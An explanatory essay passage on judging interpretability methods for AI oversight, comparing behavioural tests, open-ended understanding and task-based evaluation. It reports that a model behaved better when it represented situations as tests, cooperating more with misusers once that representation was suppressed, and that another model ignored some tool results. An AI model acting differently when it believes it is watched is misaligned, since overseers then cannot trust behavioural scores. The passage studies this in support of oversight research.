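Testing behaviour may be enough if an overseer's job is to prevent harmful behaviour. The best argument for this is that harm comes from what a system does, which people can observe without deciding what any feature means. Before anyone used an NLA to investigate, behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 ignored some tool results. When Anthropic investigated why some bad behaviour in Mythos Preview had become more common during later training, the features gave no clear answer, but searching the training data for matching phrases and commands sometimes did.

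But tests cover only the situations someone thought of, and a model may act differently when it represents a situation as a test. Anthropic suppressed such representations in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated its behavioural audits. Bad behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing unrelated directions had smaller or no clear effects, so general disruption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even with the suppression, the model behaved better than an unsuppressed Opus 4.6. An overseer could not have learned from ordinary behavioural scores how much those scores depended on the model representing the situation as a test.

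Other researchers may want to understand models without a particular task in mind. One reason to do so is that nobody can list every problem in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the cause of the Russian answers if the NLA's text had not suggested it. Knowledge of how a model works may also remain useful in situations that existing tests don't cover, as Newton's laws do on Mars.

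Researchers can feel they understand a model when they don't, and without a task they may never find out. The story about native speakers was only a plausible guess until the researchers found the faulty training data. People can study a model out of curiosity, but an overseer who relies on the results needs some evidence that they are right.

A third approach is to judge interpretability by whether it helps people with tasks such as finding or repairing a fault. This allows a direct comparison between features, NLAs and simpler methods, and can show that a method with good description scores doesn't help. For example, a reader could have predicted the chocolate feature perfectly without finding the model's underlying fault.

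However, success on one task may be weak evidence of success on the next. In the experiment with the invented Oxford study, the researchers knew the answer in advance, and whether NLAs were useful depended on which data the agents could search. A method that fails to find a planted fault might still reveal a natural one that nobody was looking for. This is a good reason to use many tasks, including real investigations, and to have both people and AI agents attempt them.

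For oversight, the strongest case is for judging feature descriptions by how well they help people with tasks, because *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Incomplete descriptions can help reduce harm, and even partly false NLA text can help if people check what it suggests.
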